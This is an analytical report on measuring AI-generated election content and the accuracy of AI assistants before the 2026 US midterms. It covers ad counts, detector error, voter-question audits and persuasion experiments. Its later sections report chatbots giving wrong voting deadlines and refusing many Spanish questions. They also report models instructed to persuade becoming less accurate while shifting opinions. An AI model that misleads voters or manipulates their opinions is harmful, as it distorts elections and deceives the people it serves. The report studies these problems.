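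Fact-checkers rated their own competence in dealing with AI-generated disinformation at 6.1 out of 7, academics at 5.3 and journalists at 5.1. Weikmann and colleagues point out that they recorded only self-assessments. An index that gave more weight to confident experts would favour the fact-checkers without evidence that their judgments are better. V-Dem similarly uses experts' stated confidence to weight its starting estimates.

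*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, by Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), reports a smaller survey with a wider range of professions. Of the 454 experts whom the researchers contacted directly, 54 responded between July 2025 and March 2026. Among the respondents, 78% named election interference through deepfake video as one of the most urgent risks, and 46% named each of the next most common choices, cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfake imagery. One heading in the paper lists voice-cloning fraud as the most urgent risk, but election interference ranks first in the results beneath it.

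The respondents agreed much less about remedies. Government regulation got the most votes for most effective strategy, at 30%, but 15% called it the least effective. Media literacy got 26% of votes for most effective and 24% for least effective. Respondents mostly rated each strategy favourably on its own, so they disagreed about which should come first.

The choice of experts and questions probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the 78% and IPIE's finding that researchers worry more about platforms than about generative AI. Loth and colleagues selected people for their work on AI-driven disinformation and asked them about AI threats. About 39% were AI researchers or developers. IPIE recruited from several disciplines and asked about the information environment as a whole. Loth and colleagues had no respondents based in Africa or Latin America, and they acknowledge that they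 measured perceptions rather than observed effects.

The mix of professions on a panel would affect an index that aims to show change over time. On a scale from 0 to 100, journalists and academics differ by about 16 points on whether people will stop believing what they see. If an index began with a panel of academics and later drew 30% of its experts from journalism, its score on that question would worsen by about five points even if no expert changed their mind.

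## Counting AI-generated and false content

To count AI-generated and false posts, ads and images, researchers have to find the items, decide which ones AI made, and decide which ones are false. A change in how they do any of these steps can look like a change in the campaign. The easiest approach is to rely on what campaigns themselves report.

### Labels and expense reports

Some campaigns label their AI-generated material, and some list AI companies in the expense reports they file with regulators. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) checked both in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They started with 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator in US elections from 2023 to 2025, and collected text and images from campaign websites and X accounts, along with emails from a public archive. They could find no website or account for many candidates, so they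 could score the AI content of only about 7,100.

The researchers found almost no AI labels. One website stated that it contained AI-made content, without specifying which parts. On X, two of the researchers checked 505 randomly chosen posts with images that an AI detector had flagged, and found no label from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Some of those images were probably not AI-generated, but even if only a quarter of them were AI-generated, that would be about 126 unlabeled AI-generated images.

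Campaigns have a reason not to label AI content. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI label rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. A count of labels also depends on both how much AI content campaigns publish and what share of it they label. If a state passes a labelling law and campaigns obey it, the count could double without any increase in AI content.

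Expense reports have a similar weakness. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates, in federal races and in four states, who had reported paying for AI tools and whose campaign material they could test. The detectors flagged nothing from 48% of these candidates, although the paper's discussion section puts the flagged share at 54%, which implies 46%. Most of the tools handle outreach or logistics, such as organising calls to donors, and don't write anything for a website. Only four candidates paid for a tool that can generate images or other graphical content. The 48% therefore includes both campaigns whose AI content the detectors missed and campaigns that never published any.

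Expense reports also often miss AI use. A candidate who uses a free chatbot reports no spending on it, and one who hires a consultant may not know that the consultant used AI. The reports help identify which campaigns bought AI tools, but they are a poor guide to how much AI content voters saw.

### Ads that researchers track by hand

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US political advertising, published running totals of AI-generated ads before the November 2026 midterms. The May and September figures come from its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The numbers of ads with and without a disclaimer are estimates from the published percentages.

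| 2026 | AI ads found so far | Spending on them | With an AI disclaimer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 16 (48%) | 17 |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 51 (31%) | 113 |
| Mid-October | 220 | Over $137 million | 59 (27%) | 161 |

Some of the growth came from more searching. In May, the project found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring for deepfakes (here, videos of people doing or saying things they never did). Its staff had only just started checking ads for other signs of AI. By September, the list also included ads that staff had flagged and the team had confirmed, some of which may have aired before May.

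The ads with disclaimers can help separate real growth in AI ads from the effect of better searching, because the project searched for disclaimers from the start. Between May and October, the number of ads with disclaimers rose a little less than fourfold, while the number without them rose more than ninefold. If AI ads overall grew at the same rate as those with disclaimers, better searching explains the rest of the nearly sevenfold increase in the total. This estimate is rough, because many state laws require labels only in the last 90 days or so before an election, so labelled ads should become more common in the autumn anyway. New staff may also have found labelled ads that earlier searches missed.

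The project could answer the question properly by sorting its final list by the date each ad first aired, so that the same search would cover every month. It partly did this in May, when it reported that 20 of the 33 ads had first aired since the beginning of April.

The project added about 1.3 AI ads a day between its May and September totals, and 1.4 a day between September and October. Over the same periods, spending on AI ads rose from about $0.6 million a day to $1.4 million. Campaigns spend more on all kinds of ads as an election approaches, so AI ads' share of total spending would be a better measure. In May, AI ads made up about 1% of the just under $2 billion that campaigns for Congress and governor had spent.

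*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, reports that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure of less than $50,000. The project that produced the 2024 figure described its tracking of AI ads as a new line of analysis in May 2026, so it probably searched less thoroughly in 2024. The true ratio is therefore probably smaller, but spending clearly grew. In a survey reported by Greenwood, 83% of political professionals used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier.

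Deck also reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, compared with 81% in October. These groups would have needed to add about 200 ads in the last three weeks, while nobody else added any, to raise the share that far. It's more likely that the 90% refers to spending or that the project changed how it counted.

### AI detectors and the candidates' own material

Hand tracking is too slow for tens of thousands of posts, so Gueorguieva and colleagues used AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made a piece of content. For text they used Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each passage from 0 (no AI assistance) to 1 (fully AI-generated). For images they used GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose AI model, to give a yes or no on whether each was AI-generated. They flagged a text if Pangram labelled it "AI" or "Mixed", so the flagged texts include some that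 people and AI wrote together.

| Share flagged | Websites | X | Email | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.5% of 12,206 | 8.2% of 15,714 | 3.7% of 2,076 | 7.6% of 29,996 |
| Images | 10.5% of 464 | 6.1% of 104,098 | Not tested | 6.1% of 104,562 |

The 10.5% figure for website images is not comparable with the other figures. To save resources, the researchers collected website images only from candidates whose text the detector had already flagged, and those candidates are more likely than others to use AI images.

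They also gave each candidate a score from 0 to 1, which they call magnitude. For text, it is the average AI score with longer passages counting for more, where *w* is a passage's length and *f* its score:

text magnitude = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For images, it is the share that the detector flagged. The combined score averages the two according to how many items of each kind the candidate published:

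magnitude = (number of texts × text magnitude + number of images × image magnitude) / (number of texts + number of images)

Suppose a candidate has a policy page of 900 words with an AI score of 0.1, a post of 100 words with a score of 0.9, and eight images, one of which the detector flags. The text magnitude is (90 + 90)/1,000, or 0.18, the image magnitude is 1/8, or 0.125, and the combined score is (2 × 0.18 + 8 × 0.125)/10, or about 0.14. The images get four-fifths of the weight because there are eight of them and only two texts, even though the policy page is much more substantial. The study collected more than three times as many images as texts, so image detection has a large effect on the scores of candidates who post on X.

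The second measure, modality, applies the same calculation to one channel at a time. Among the 130 candidates with material from all three channels, X had the highest average score (0.071), followed by email (0.057) and websites (0.027). Campaigns may use AI more for quick social media posts than for policy pages, but the detector is also less reliable on short texts, and the X posts averaged 125 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 536 for website samples.

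Average scores rose between 2024 and 2025, from 0.057 to 0.076 for state house candidates and from 0.062 to 0.135 for the US House. The 2025 US House figure comes from six special elections with 12 candidates. Regular state legislative elections took place in 44 states in 2024 and only two in 2025. Different places voted each year, which makes the years hard to compare, as with PEI's yearly averages. The researchers collected the material after the elections, so some websites may contain text that campaigns added later.

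Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers, the largest difference between types of candidate. Republicans scored only about 5% higher than Democrats, although the Wesleyan Media Project found nearly seven times as many AI ads from Republicans. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because outside groups run ads too, and a campaign that would never broadcast a deepfake may still use AI to write emails. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not analyse video, so their study can't measure the kind of content that worries people most.

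### Whether state laws make a difference

By the end of 2025, 26 states had laws on AI in elections. Most require labels, two prohibit certain content, and nearly all cover only deceptive material. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates with similar funding, party and office. Candidates scored about 6% higher for AI content in states with a labelling law, and about 15% higher in states with a prohibition, than in states with no law. This doesn't show that the laws encourage AI use, because legislators may act where campaigns already use it heavily.

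Their second comparison deals with this better. It uses a model with a fixed effect for each state and each year:

score = state effect + year effect + β × (law in force) + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting features of a state, such as its political culture, and the year effect for the general spread of AI. β is then the difference between candidates running under a law and similar candidates in the same state before the law, after allowing for changes in other states. Fourteen states changed status during the study and provide this comparison.

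| Candidates | Number | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues report no overall association between the laws and AI content, though the laws were associated with modestly less of it among federal candidates. The estimated differences are not small compared with the scores, which average about 0.06. The researchers transformed the scores before fitting the model, but this hardly changes values this low, so the estimates can be roughly compared with that average. The interval for all candidates runs from a decrease that would remove nearly all detectable AI content to an increase of more than a third. The study therefore doesn't show whether the laws work.

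The federal result is also fragile. Outside 2024, the study's list includes only 18 federal candidates, all in special elections, so it has few people who ran for Congress in the same state both before and after a law. The laws do not cover most AI content. A campaign that uses AI to draft its page on school funding breaks no rule in most states, so a law could stop every deceptive deepfake without lowering these scores much. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that the differences do not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

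### Correcting for detector error

A detector's raw count can be too high or too low, depending on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that it flags, and specificity is the share of other items that it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence is the true share of AI-generated items in the whole collection. The detector flags some real cases and some false ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

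Solving this for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Gueorguieva and colleagues did not apply this correction, but they did check their image detector, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had labeled AI-generated. The detector agreed with the earlier labels 78.3% of the time, missed AI-generated images in 16.5% of cases and wrongly flagged others in 5.2%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all 340 images, and the error rates within each half are twice as high. The detector therefore missed about 33% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged about 10.4% of the others, for a sensitivity of about 0.67 and a specificity of about 0.90.

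With the unrounded specificity of 0.896, the corrected share of AI-generated images is:

(0.061 + 0.896 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.896 − 1) = −0.043 / 0.566 = −7.6%

At the false-alarm rate measured in the check, the detector would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if none were AI-generated. It flagged only 6.1%, so correcting for that rate gives a negative share, which is impossible. The false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower on the campaign images than on the test images. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the check included 170 non-AI images and the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 7% to 16%, which is above 6.1%.

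The labels may be part of the reason. They came from a study of X posts about the 2024 election by Zhiyi Chen and colleagues, who used an older AI model to sort the images. If that model missed some AI-generated images, the check would have counted a false alarm whenever GPT-5.4-mini correctly flagged one of them. Campaign photographs may also be easier to recognise as real than the memes and edited pictures that ordinary users post.

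The table shows how much the answer depends on specificity, assuming that sensitivity stays at 0.67.

| Specificity on campaign images | Corrected share of AI-generated images |
|---|---|
| 0.896 (from the check) | −7.6% (impossible) |
| 0.94 | 0.2% |
| 0.96 | 3.3% |
| 0.98 | 6.3% |
| 1.00 | 9.1% |

The true share of AI-generated images could therefore be almost zero or about one and a half times the 6.1% that the detector flagged. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their measures as a lower bound on actual use. They consider the detector conservative because it missed AI-generated images more often than it wrongly flagged other images, in a sample where half of the images were AI-generated. When AI-generated images are rare, however, false alarms can far outnumber misses. Among 1,000 images of which 50 are AI-generated, the same error rates would produce about 99 false alarms and 16 misses.

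The text figure is probably sounder. The study has no comparable check for text, but it cites independent evaluations in which Pangram rarely flagged human writing as AI-generated. If Pangram caught 90% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text, the observed 7.6% would correct to 7.4%. For short posts on X, if Pangram caught the same share of AI text but wrongly flagged 5% of human text, the observed 8.2% would fall to 3.8%.

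Trends are easier to measure than levels, provided the error rates stay the same. The observed share then moves in the same direction as the true share, but by less. With the rates from the image check, a true rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 5.7. But image generators improve, and detectors may miss more of their output. Suppose specificity is 0.98 and the true share rises from 5% to 8%, while sensitivity falls from 0.67 to 0.40. The observed share would drop from 5.3% to 5.0%, and anyone relying on it would think that AI use had levelled off.

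Researchers could guard against this by repeating the check for every election on images like the ones they are counting. Campaign photographs from before 2020 would be a good test of specificity, since almost none of them can be AI-generated. To test sensitivity, researchers could use the latest AI tools to make images in the style of current campaign posts.

### Incident databases and fact-checks

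Some organisations keep lists of harmful events involving AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and groups them into incidents, which an AI system summarises and classifies. One entry, *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, covers deepfake videos by several campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 AI ads by October, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of AI-generated items.

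The same entry includes the claim that the ads are eroding voters' trust, and the system classified this harm as having already happened. It may have happened, but a collection of news articles about ads can't establish that. Incident counts also rise when journalists become more interested in AI. The counts are most useful for finding cases to study, particularly in countries where nobody tracks ads.

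Another measure is the share of fact-checks that involve AI. Because it covers claims that fact-checkers have examined, it comes closer to measuring whether voters were misled. Shares for 2024 were low. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet, concluded that AI had not played an outsized role in misinformation about that year's US election, and that people who wanted to mislead voters had mostly used older techniques, such as staged images or real ones with false descriptions.

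A rise in fact-checks about AI content may not mean that AI fakes have become more common, because fact-checkers choose what to check. Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 fact-checks in each of two election years, 20 of them about AI content in the first year and 100 in the second. AI fakes may have become five times as common, but editors may instead have become more interested in them, or the fakes may have become easier to expose. When the governor of Texas posted an apparently AI-made image of a Senate candidate, PolitiFact reported that Google's Gemini had found that most or all of the image came from Google's own AI tools. That kind of check may not work on images made with other companies' tools.

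Each fact-check counts once, whether ten people or ten million saw the false claim. The AI-related share of fact-checks can also fall while the number of AI fakes grows, if other kinds of falsehood grow faster. Outlets should therefore publish the number of AI-related checks along with the share, and record how they chose which claims to check.

### Random samples of what people see

The European Union has gone furthest towards measuring false content regularly without depending on what journalists or fact-checkers happen to notice. Its code on disinformation began as a voluntary agreement with large platforms and became part of the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, in July 2025. The code calls for "structural indicators" of disinformation. *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers working with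 the European Digital Media Observatory developed these indicators over several rounds.

A group led by Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, has applied the indicators twice, in *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) and *SIMODS Report 2* (2026). Both rounds covered six platforms, including TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The researchers collected millions of posts, mostly by searching for keywords on the Russia–Ukraine war, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, or 12,000 in total, and professional fact-checkers judged them.

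The researchers weighted the sample by views, so a post with a million views was a thousand times as likely to be included as one with a thousand. Weighting can greatly change the result. If 99 accurate posts have ten views each and one false post has 990, 1% of the posts are false, but the false post gets half of the views. The weighted sample measures what people were likely to see, which matters more to an election than the number of false posts on a server.

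TikTok had the highest prevalence of false or misleading content in both rounds, at about 20% in the first and 25% in the second. These are shares of views on posts about the five topics, not of all views on TikTok. With 500 posts, a result of 25% for one country has a sampling error of about plus or minus four points. Pooling the four countries reduces this to about two points, so the rise is probably too large to be explained by sampling error. But these margins don't account for fact-checkers sometimes disagreeing about a post, or for the choice of keywords, which affects which posts are included.

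In *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, Science Feedback presents the broad agreement between the two rounds as evidence that the method is good enough for long-term monitoring. The agreement is good evidence that the method is reliable but weaker evidence that it is valid, because a keyword list that missed the same false posts in both rounds would also give consistent results.

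The second round added an indicator for AI-generated misinformation. Health accounted for 61% of cases on YouTube and 57% on TikTok, often through fake doctors or imitations of real ones, so political content is only part of a fairly small category. Splitting 500 posts evenly across topics would leave 100 on national politics for each platform and country. Researchers would need about 680 political posts in each round to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in false political posts from 10% to 15% between two rounds. A version for elections would have to sample politics much more heavily.

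The researchers collected the second round's posts in October 2025 and published the report in March 2026, too late to give a warning before a vote. Samples of public posts also leave out private messages and the answers that AI assistants give to individual voters.

### Why AI-made does not mean false

Even a perfect detector could only show what AI made, which is different from what misleads voters.

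| | Accurate | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | A policy page that AI helped to draft | A fake video of a candidate saying something they never said |
| Made without AI | A candidate's own speech | An old news article that someone passes off as current, as in Ghana in 2024 |

Some cases don't fit neatly into any cell. In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, read out posts from X. PolitiFact explained that Talarico had written the posts but had never read them aloud on camera. A count of AI ads would include this one, but a fact-checker who checked only the quotations would find nothing wrong.

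*Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, concluded that the wave of deepfakes expected in 2024 did not arrive. People used generative AI mainly for entertainment, satire and efficiency, and in some Global South countries most manipulated content still came from simple editing.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed every case that *WIRED* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They identified what AI had done in each case and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the deceptive cases,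 Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI, by hiring an actor or editing an existing video.

On this evidence, half the items in a count of "election deepfakes" could be harmless, and a ban on AI would not have stopped the other half. But the 78 cases are only those that journalists noticed, so they can't be used to estimate the harmless share of all AI content. Routine uses such as drafting emails rarely make the news, which suggests that the harmless share is higher than half. Convincing fakes that nobody has exposed would lower it.

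The cost argument is also stronger for 2024 than for 2026. An actor can imitate a candidate once for little money. But before generative AI, producing a thousand versions of a false claim, each for a different town and in the local language, would have required a large staff, and now one person can do it.

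## Accuracy and influence of AI assistants that voters consult

In June 2026, Meta's AI assistant twice gave 4 November as the date of the US midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism, found the error while testing the assistant. If the assistant had given a voter the same answer, the mistake would not have appeared in any count of public posts or ads.

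AI assistants also give different answers to different users. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies these differences. Its researchers think it is too early to reach firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Because the answers are private, researchers who want to measure accuracy have to audit the assistants, which means asking them voters' questions and checking the replies.

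### How many voters ask

The best figures on AI use before the midterms come from a national poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Some of those who planned to use AI will not have done so.

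Surveys that ask people whether they use AI may miss those who read AI-generated text without choosing to. About half of US adults use chatbots, but 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Someone who searched for a registration deadline and read the summary might not describe that as using AI.

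Many people who use chatbots do not use them for politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they had never used one to learn about politics. Another 24% had used one to check something they had seen or heard, and 37% were at least somewhat comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate.

### How an audit works

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) chose ten states for the ISD test in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, partly because the states' election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, with advice from current and former election officials, and five leading questions that contained a false or misleading claim. They put each question to six models in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers.

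Before scoring the answers to the ordinary questions, they wrote an answer key from official sources, mainly the websites of state and local election authorities. It covered the basic answer and any deadlines, exceptions and expected changes in the law. An AI model compared each answer with the key and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then assigned one of these codes:

1. accurate, specific and clear
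2. correct at its core, but a voter who followed it could still fail, for example by missing a required step
3. outdated
4. wrong for some other reason

A separate code covered refusals to answer. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and about 12% were outdated or wrong.

Arizona shows why the answer key needs so much detail. Voters there can confirm the signature on their mail ballot if officials could not match it. For elections with a federal office, the deadline used to be five business days after Election Day, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. Five of the six models gave the old deadline. In 2026, a voter who relied on that answer could have arrived on Tuesday 10 November, two days after the real deadline of Sunday 8 November.

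De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language. An assistant can give different answers to the same question, so one run can miss an error. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline 20% of the time, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten runs have a chance of:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Asking the same questions repeatedly is most useful for finding which ones a product tends to get wrong. To estimate the product's average error rate, an auditor usually learns more from asking new questions than from repeating old ones.

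The wording of a voter's question also affects what the assistant tells them. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this alternative. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. Voters who have never heard of the digits are more likely to ask the broader question.

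Each model was asked 150 ordinary questions in each language. In English, GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, but with so few questions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight points. Chance can't easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the four other models, which scored between 61% and 66%.

Answers in Spanish were worse, with 55% accurate and complete. Most of the drop came from missing details rather than false statements. On whether a voter could vote by mail, 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

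### The developer interface and the public product

De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which let software send questions automatically. Meta offered no comparable access, so analysts typed the questions into its public chatbot. Developer interfaces make large audits practical, but models reached this way may lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their public products.

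Companies have dismissed audits for testing models through developer interfaces. In early 2024, the non-profit outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton tested five models this way. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the test did not reproduce how people normally use a chatbot, PBS reported.

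Public chatbots may answer election questions differently from the developer versions of the same models, as Meta argued. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a later test of public chatbots. When asked where to vote in a Philadelphia postcode, ChatGPT gave a government website and a valid phone number, whereas the developer version had earlier given an unofficial site. But the tests were months apart, so an update to the model could also explain the difference. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both versions on the same day.

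Public products can also change during a study. States United, a US non-profit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in autumn 2025 and again in January and February 2026. Around 2 February, Google began replacing many of its summaries with lists of links. Before the change, 56% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the lists did.

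The change also makes the study's most encouraging result harder to interpret. Factual errors fell from 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's to zero across 402 answers in the second round. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of its answers were bare lists of links, which make no claims about voting and so cannot contain factual errors. An index of assistants' accuracy should therefore report the number of answers that contained usable information alongside the error rate. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by having its assistant answer fewer questions.

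### Seven platforms before the midterms

Innovating for the Public Good, a US non-profit, ran a much larger audit during the 2026 campaign, covering 151,872 answers from seven platforms about 63 competitive races (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions reflect what people search for, although people may phrase things differently when they talk to a chatbot.

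In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of answers that were wrong or outdated was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

NPR, the US public radio network, obtained replies from the companies for *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

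If the web results were comparable, the interface probably does not explain most of Claude's errors. The ISD audit also put Claude well behind GPT-5.5, but it reached both through developer interfaces, so it can't settle whether the interface matters. Anthropic had published its own test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, in which two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. One of them, Sonnet 4.6, gave complete and accurate answers to 64% of ISD's ordinary English questions. How often a model searches the web is therefore a poor measure of answer quality, since the model can still find an old page or misread a new one.

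The overall error rate of 13.9% may differ from the rate at which voters got wrong answers, because voters do not use the seven platforms equally. Suppose that nine voters ask ChatGPT for every one who asks Claude. With error rates of 10% for ChatGPT and 33% for Claude, voters would get a wrong answer about 12% of the time (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 33), but a simple average of the two rates is about 22%. To estimate how often voters get wrong answers, auditors need to weight each product's error rate by its use.

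In the non-profit's audit, AI assistants refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date, but it leaves the voter without the information.

### Why error rates range from 0% to 90%

Audits have published very different figures for 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May on a test at the high end, in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, including elections.

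| Audit | Election questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Common questions, mostly in three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Voting rules in ten states | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong | 13.9% |
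| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Voting rules in ten states | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Election news and politics | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Election news and politics | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of answers failed when only outdated or false statements counted, and that counting missing details too raised the rate to 29%. The choice of questions also matters, since state deadlines have definite answers, while an account of a campaign controversy can fail for many more reasons. The 12% and 13.9% figures come from different teams but are reasonably close, probably because both concern voting rules and use similar definitions of failure.

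A trend within one audit is more informative than a comparison between audits. To measure a trend, researchers would have to keep the same questions and scoring rules but update the answer key whenever the law changes.

An answer key based on published sources can also be wrong. On 20 October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated data. In *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) found Wedgewood's figures in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. Several major poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had also used the figures, so an auditor who checked the answers against those aggregators a week before the admission would have marked them correct.

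### False claims and fake media

Assistants did much better when a question contained a false claim. In the ISD audit, the assistants refuted such claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed them in 11 of 600 answers. An AI model classified the answers, and analysts checked 5% of the classifications by hand.

The models did worse on claims that are harder to disprove. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues think that assistants depend on fact-checks and news coverage to reject a falsehood, so they may fail to reject a new local rumour. The researchers asked only one question per conversation, and an assistant might give way to a user who keeps insisting.

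The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they resisted false election claims but mostly failed to recognise AI-made media. It published the results in *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, and co-author Lawrence Norden discussed them with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

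The two results are consistent. An assistant can find fact-checks that reject a familiar claim about voting machines, but a fake video that appeared an hour ago has none yet, so the assistant has to judge the video itself. This is a problem because checking information is one of the main political uses of chatbots in the Verasight poll. A voter who uploads a fake and is told it looks real may trust it more than before.

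An audit should also compare assistants with what voters would otherwise have used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made this comparison for falsehoods spread by foreign governments. Chatbots exposed users to fewer uncritical repetitions of the falsehoods than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. An assistant with a 12% error rate might therefore be more accurate than a poor website a voter would have clicked on, but less accurate than the county election office.

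### Persuasion by conversation

An assistant can also influence a vote while getting every fact right. In persuasion experiments, researchers instruct an AI model to change people's political opinions, then measure how much those opinions shift after a conversation with it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments. Almost 77,000 people in the UK took part in three experiments, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had a persuasive conversation with those who did not.

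Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models persuaded more, but that how developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size. Training a model to persuade raised the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

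The most persuasive instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but with GPT-4o it lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, opinions moved by about 16 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A model that has to keep producing facts probably runs out of well-supported ones. These results do not prove that false claims persuade better than true ones, because the persuasive conversations also contained more claims of every kind.

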